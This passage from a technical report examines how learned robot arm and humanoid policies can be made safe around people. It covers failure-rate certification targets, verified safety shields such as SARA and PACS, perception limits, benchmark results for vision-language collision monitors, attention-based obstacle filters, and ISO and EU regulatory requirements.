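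Certified safety functions must meet far stricter targets. ISO 13849-1, a standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, grades them from performance level a to e. Level d, the usual level for functions that protect people from industrial robots, allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. Showing this by testing alone, with 95% confidence, would take about three million hours of operation without such a failure. Running around the clock, one robot would need 342 years and 1,000 robots would need 125 days. If one failure occurs, the total rises to about 4.7 million hours.

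The 65,000 hours that Agility reports for its humanoids would be far too few, even if those robots had worked among people. If no dangerous failure had occurred in that time, the upper bound on the dangerous failure rate would still be 46 per million hours. The count also restarts whenever developers retrain the policy, unless they can show that the change doesn't affect safety.

For simple devices, engineers avoid these tests by adding up known failure rates. Suppose a scanner fails dangerously 0.3 times per million hours, the safety computer 0.005 times, and the circuit that stops the arm 0.4 times. The total is 0.705 dangerous failures per million hours, which is within level d. Engineers also duplicate critical parts and make the system test itself, so that one broken part doesn't remove the protection. These methods work because parts wear out at measurable rates and engineers can check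 simple logic completely.

Neither condition holds for a neural network. A network that misses a person in a dark coat hasn't worn out, and reviewing its code won't reveal the problem. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 sets more detailed requirements for safety functions and includes a table of methods for verifying them. These improvements make conventional functions easier to check, but they don't provide a failure rate for a learned policy.

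### A safety layer that can overrule the policy

Engineers usually leave the policy unverified and put a much simpler layer between it and the motors. This layer either lets through each movement the policy outputs or stops the robot, so engineers have to verify only the layer.

A policy that hesitates well still helps, because the safety layer has to act less often. Suppose people get in the arm's way ten times an hour and the policy handles 99% of these conflicts. The layer then has to act once every ten hours. To keep dangerous failures below one per million hours, it may fail in at most one of every 100,000 such cases. If the policy handled none of the conflicts, the limit would be one in ten million. This calculation works only if the policy and the layer fail independently. A smeared camera that both rely on could disable them together, so a cautious designer will require the layer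 to meet the target without help from the policy.

Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich has proved that a layer of this kind can always stop an arm in time, under stated assumptions. *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022) describes the basic method. The robot starts at rest, which counts as safe. At every control step, the layer plans one more step of the desired movement followed by a complete stop, then calculates everywhere the person could be during that time. If the planned movement and stop keep the arm clear of all those places, the arm takes the step. Otherwise, it carries out the stopping plan that passed the previous check.

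The proof is a short induction. The arm starts at rest, which counts as safe, and takes a new step only if it will have a verified stopping plan afterwards, so it always has one. The argument holds for any policy, including one that would drive the arm straight at someone.

SARA shield, the group's later system, also allows contact if the arm is moving too slowly to injure the person. The permitted energy depends on whether the arm could trap the person, according to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*. For a sharp-edged tool against a hand, the limit is 0.375 joules if the hand can move away but 0.02 joules if the arm could press the hand against a table. At one point on the arm, where the effective mass was about 4.3 kilograms, these limits would correspond to speeds of about 0.42 and 0.10 m/s.

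The group measured how much each kind of protection slowed the robot. They recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, for three minutes each beside an arm that was switched off. They then replayed the recordings to a simulated arm and compared how far it got along its route with and without protection.

| Protection | Progress compared with an unprotected arm | Proved safe under the assumptions |
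|---|---|---|
| Stop whenever anyone is within 1.17 m of the base | 7% | Yes |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 39% | No |
| Stop at the last safe moment, with no contact allowed | 59% | Yes |
| SARA shield, treating every contact as a possible trap | 82% | Yes |
| SARA shield | 93% | Yes |

Verification that forbade contact reduced this arm's progress by about 41%, and verification that permitted gentle contact reduced it by about 7%. On the real arm, with people who could see it moving, the reductions were 44% and 6%. The arm in the second row, which always moved slowly, was less safe and made less progress than the verified systems that slowed down only when necessary. It has no proof because a sharp tool can cause an injury even at 0.25 m/s.

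The proof assumes that no part of the body approaches the arm faster than 1.6 m/s, although current standards assume 2.0 m/s for hands. It also assumes that errors and delays in measuring the person's position stay within known limits, and that the arm follows its planned path closely. For the contact limits, it further assumes that the person does not actively move into the arm in a way that hurts, and that the shield has a map of every surface against which the arm could trap someone. An engineer can check most of these assumptions before installation, but a person who stumbles into the arm would violate at least one of them.

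### Stopping without confusing the policy

A safety layer can also make a learned policy fail by moving the arm somewhere that never appeared in its training data. PACS avoids this by changing only the arm's speed as it brakes along the path the policy chose. It converts each action chunk into a smooth path and checks up to 1,000 times a second that the arm can still stop safely. Römer and colleagues also gave the policy camera images and joint positions but no measurement of speed, so that slowing down would not produce inputs unlike those in its training data.

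In the block-sorting task, the arm finished 80% of runs with PACS and 43% with a control barrier function that pushed it away from people. The barrier function often pushed the arm into positions from which the policy couldn't recover. In simulation, PACS completed 69% of runs when set to allow no contact and 70% with its protection switched off.

An arm that can only brake along its path can't move out of a person's way. If someone leans on the table in front of it, the arm waits until they leave. The policy could learn to retreat, as in HABIT, while PACS checks that each retreat is safe. None of the studies described here tested this combination, but it seems a good way to get both yielding and a guaranteed stop.

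### The problem moves to perception

All these proofs require the position of every person nearby. SARA shield got it from a motion-tracking system, which few factories and almost no homes have. That system has a small measurement error, but cameras and a neural network used in its place could miss someone completely. The layer can allow for a hand being three centimetres from where the network locates it, but if the network doesn't detect a person at all, the layer can work correctly and still verify a path through the space where that person is standing.

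Frequent measurements help less than they seem to. Suppose a network misses a person in 1% of images. If the misses were independent, the chance of five in a row would be one in ten billion. But a network that misses someone crouching behind a box will probably miss them in the next image too, because the two images are almost identical.

Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, describe a factory robot that worked without a fence, relying on a network to estimate from laser scans which parts of the workspace were occupied. The robot slowed when something entered an outer zone and stopped when it entered an inner one. In 5 hours and 10 minutes, the robot soldered cables to 108 motors, pausing or slowing when workers approached.

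This is good evidence that the robot can do useful work near people, but not that it rarely fails to detect them. Workers had to load or unload the cell every 12 to 15 minutes, about 20 to 25 visits in all. Even if the monitor responded correctly every time, by the calculation above it could still miss up to 11–14% of visits. Measured in hours, the upper bound is about one dangerous failure every 1.7 hours, roughly 600,000 times the maximum rate allowed for performance level d.

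### Can a vision-language model tell a near miss from a collision?

*Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration* (Wang, Xu and Huang, May 2026) tested whether general-purpose models that interpret images can tell when a person is at risk. Its benchmark, TouchSafeBench, used 2,940 simulated episodes in which a robot followed a person or moved objects near one. Each test clip consisted of images from three moments. In one task, the model had to decide whether the robot was safe, touching the surroundings or touching the person. In the other, it had to decide whether either kind of collision was about to happen.

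Some clips were deliberate near misses, in which the robot and the person came within 1.5 metres of each other but didn't touch. A monitor that raises an alarm for these clips would cause needless stops. The table shows results with images from four cameras. The macro-F1 score combines missed cases and false alarms for each answer, then averages the results across the three answers. A perfect score is 100, and random guessing would score about 33.

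| Observer | Recognising the current state | Warning of a collision | Near misses that triggered an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.2 | 47.5 | 74.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.2 | 48.9 | 70.0% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 46.3 | 40.8 | 34.0% |
| Human expert | 74.1 | 75.3 | 22.2% |

If a worker passes close to the robot 20 times an hour without danger, a monitor with GPT-5.5's false-alarm rate would stop the robot about 15 times. Even with these stops, the worker would not be reliably protected, because the models identified an imminent collision with a person only 57% of the time, averaged across image types.

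A model can also have a low false-alarm rate because it detects too little. Given only an overhead map of the paths, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 raised an alarm in 6% of near misses, but its score for recognising the current state fell to 24.2. The models were worst at recognising when the robot had hit furniture or a wall, with an average accuracy of 21%. In the warning task, about half of their errors in such cases were predictions of a collision with the person instead.

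The problem seems to be measuring distance rather than drawing conclusions from it. Wang and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.5 on recordings of a real robot among people. The model's answers followed from its own estimates of distance and movement in 49 of 50 clips per task, but those estimates matched the true positions poorly. It raised an alarm in 10 of 12 near misses. These results suggest that a separate distance sensor would help more than a prompt asking the model to be careful.

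Three still images are a harder test than continuous video, and even the one human expert, who judged a subset of the clips, was far from perfect. Developers have released stronger models since May, so these scores don't measure what the best current models can do. Testing would still need to show a very low miss rate over a very large number of cases before a newer model could replace a scanner.

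### Filters that use the policy's own attention

Another way to protect moving obstacles is to use information already inside the policy. Many VLAs contain hundreds of attention heads, parts of the network that determine which areas of an image influence the next movement. In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (June 2026) found that one head in π0.5 reliably focused on the object the robot was about to take. Their filter, KNOWS, treats that object as the target and every other tracked object as an obstacle. It updates the obstacles' positions 20 times a second and uses a control barrier function to keep the gripper away from them.

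The comparison filter in the tests received the obstacle's exact position at the start of each run but no updates after that. The table shows results averaged over four sets of simulated tasks.

| Obstacles and filter | Task success | Runs with a collision | Success without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still, no filter | 56% | 82% | 16% |
| Still, position fixed at the start | 70% | 21% | 59% |
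| Still, KNOWS | 69% | 27% | 57% |
| Moving, no filter | 69% | 76% | 21% |
| Moving, position fixed at the start | 64% | 71% | 26% |
| Moving, KNOWS | 69% | 27% | 56% |

When obstacles moved, the filter without updates was hardly better than no filter, while KNOWS cut collisions by about two-thirds. The obstacles were objects, though, and a collision in 27% of runs would be unacceptable with people. Park and colleagues say their condition is a practical margin rather than a proof of safety. They also guard only the gripper, so the forearm or elbow can still hit something.

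Using the policy's attention has a further drawback near people because the filter no longer fails independently of the policy. If the policy mistakes a hand for its target, the filter may remove the hand from the list of obstacles just when the hand needs protection. KNOWS keeps every object on the list when no target stands out, but that doesn't help if the policy is confidently wrong. A designer could reduce this danger by making the filter always treat people as obstacles.

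*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal and Raghunathan, 2026) extends the protected area to the wrist and forearm. Across six simulated conditions, the filter reduced the share of runs with a collision from 66% to 27% and raised collision-free success from 29% to 50%. On a real arm, contact with the obstacle fell from 11 of 16 runs to 3 of 16. With so few runs, however, the true contact rate with the filter could be as high as about 42%.

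When the two filters can't find a safe movement, KNOWS commands the arm to stop, while Agarwal and Raghunathan's filter executes the policy's original movement and records that it did so. Executing the original movement keeps an experiment running, but near a person it removes the protection when it is most needed. PACS has the best response of these systems because it already has a verified stopping plan. Tests should therefore create situations with no safe movement and record what the robot does, since an average collision rate can hide a bad default.

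### Standards for people detectors and AI

A camera system can detect people without learning to recognise them. IEC TS 61496-4-3, a technical specification for protective devices, covers stereo vision, in which two cameras a fixed distance apart measure depth from the differences between their images. Such a device can react to any solid object in the protected zone, so testers can check it with standard test pieces. A network trained to recognise people may respond quite differently to a test cylinder and to a child under a blanket, so the specification doesn't settle how to certify that kind of network.

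ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety, distinguishes AI that carries out a safety function from AI that only affects how often that function has to act. A network that detects people and triggers the stop is the first kind. A policy that makes the robot hesitate before a separate scanner has to stop it can be the second kind. The second kind is much easier to certify, which is a strong practical reason to keep the hesitation policy separate from the safety function.

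The report gives guidance, and ISO/IEC TS 22440 is meant to go further. NVIDIA described the specification as upcoming when it launched its safety platform, Halos for Robotics. Agility Robotics, which is contributing to the specification, wants it to cover monitoring after deployment and measured performance, including how well a system detects its own AI failures. Monitoring matters because people, clothing and workplaces change, but it won't reveal that a robot missed a person unless another sensor recorded them.

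NVIDIA also runs an inspection laboratory for companies that use its platform. The laboratory checks that a manufacturer's product integrates the Halos hardware and software correctly and meets the relevant safety, AI and cybersecurity requirements. It issues an inspection report and certificate, which the manufacturer takes to an independent agency, such as TÜV Rheinland or UL Solutions, that decides whether to certify the whole system. NVIDIA counts 43 members, of which 23 work on robotics, 16 on self-driving vehicles and 4 on both. Agility is using the laboratory for Digit.

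The programme can spare manufacturers from repeating the same checks of a chip or operating system. But a certified chip can still run a network that fails to detect people, so the manufacturer has to supply separate evidence for the detector. NVIDIA also has a conflict of interest, because it sells the platform, inspects products that use it, and helps to lead the work on TS 22440. The laboratory's accreditation and the independent final decision reduce this conflict, but the certification agency should still examine the detector's test data for itself.

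The trailer-loading system from the first section shows what such an examination should include. TÜV Rheinland inspected its safety concept, which is an earlier step than certifying an installed system. The software discards camera reports that arrive too late, so that it doesn't act on old information. A tester should delay the report that a worker has entered, and check that the forklift's own protection comes back on. If the software discarded the late report and did nothing else, the forklift could continue with its sensors muted.

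### What EU law requires

The EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, will replace the Machinery Directive in early 2027, as Agility Robotics notes. Unlike ISO 10218, it is law, and it covers machines for homes as well as workplaces. Part A of its Annex I lists safety components that use machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", and systems of this kind built into a machine. An independent organisation appointed under EU rules has to assess these safety functions, even if the manufacturer follows a recognised standard.

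It is unclear whether this applies to a network that developers train before sale and never change afterwards. A manufacturer could argue that such a network doesn't evolve, but it can miss people for the same reasons as one that keeps learning, so it would be wise to plan for an outside assessment.

Under the safety requirements in Annex III, a machine with self-evolving behaviour must not act beyond its defined task and range of movement, and people must be able to correct it at any time. The machine must also record data about the decisions its safety software makes, and the manufacturer must keep this data for a year. These records could help investigators work out why a robot failed to stop, provided they include the sensor readings as well as the software's output.

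The regulation also requires a machine, where relevant, to respond to people appropriately, in words or through movement, and to communicate what it is about to do in a way that operators can understand. An arm that freezes without showing whether it is waiting or broken might therefore be a legal problem as well as a practical one. The regulation doesn't set a maximum rate of missed people or needless stops, so manufacturers and assessors still have to agree on what rates are acceptable.
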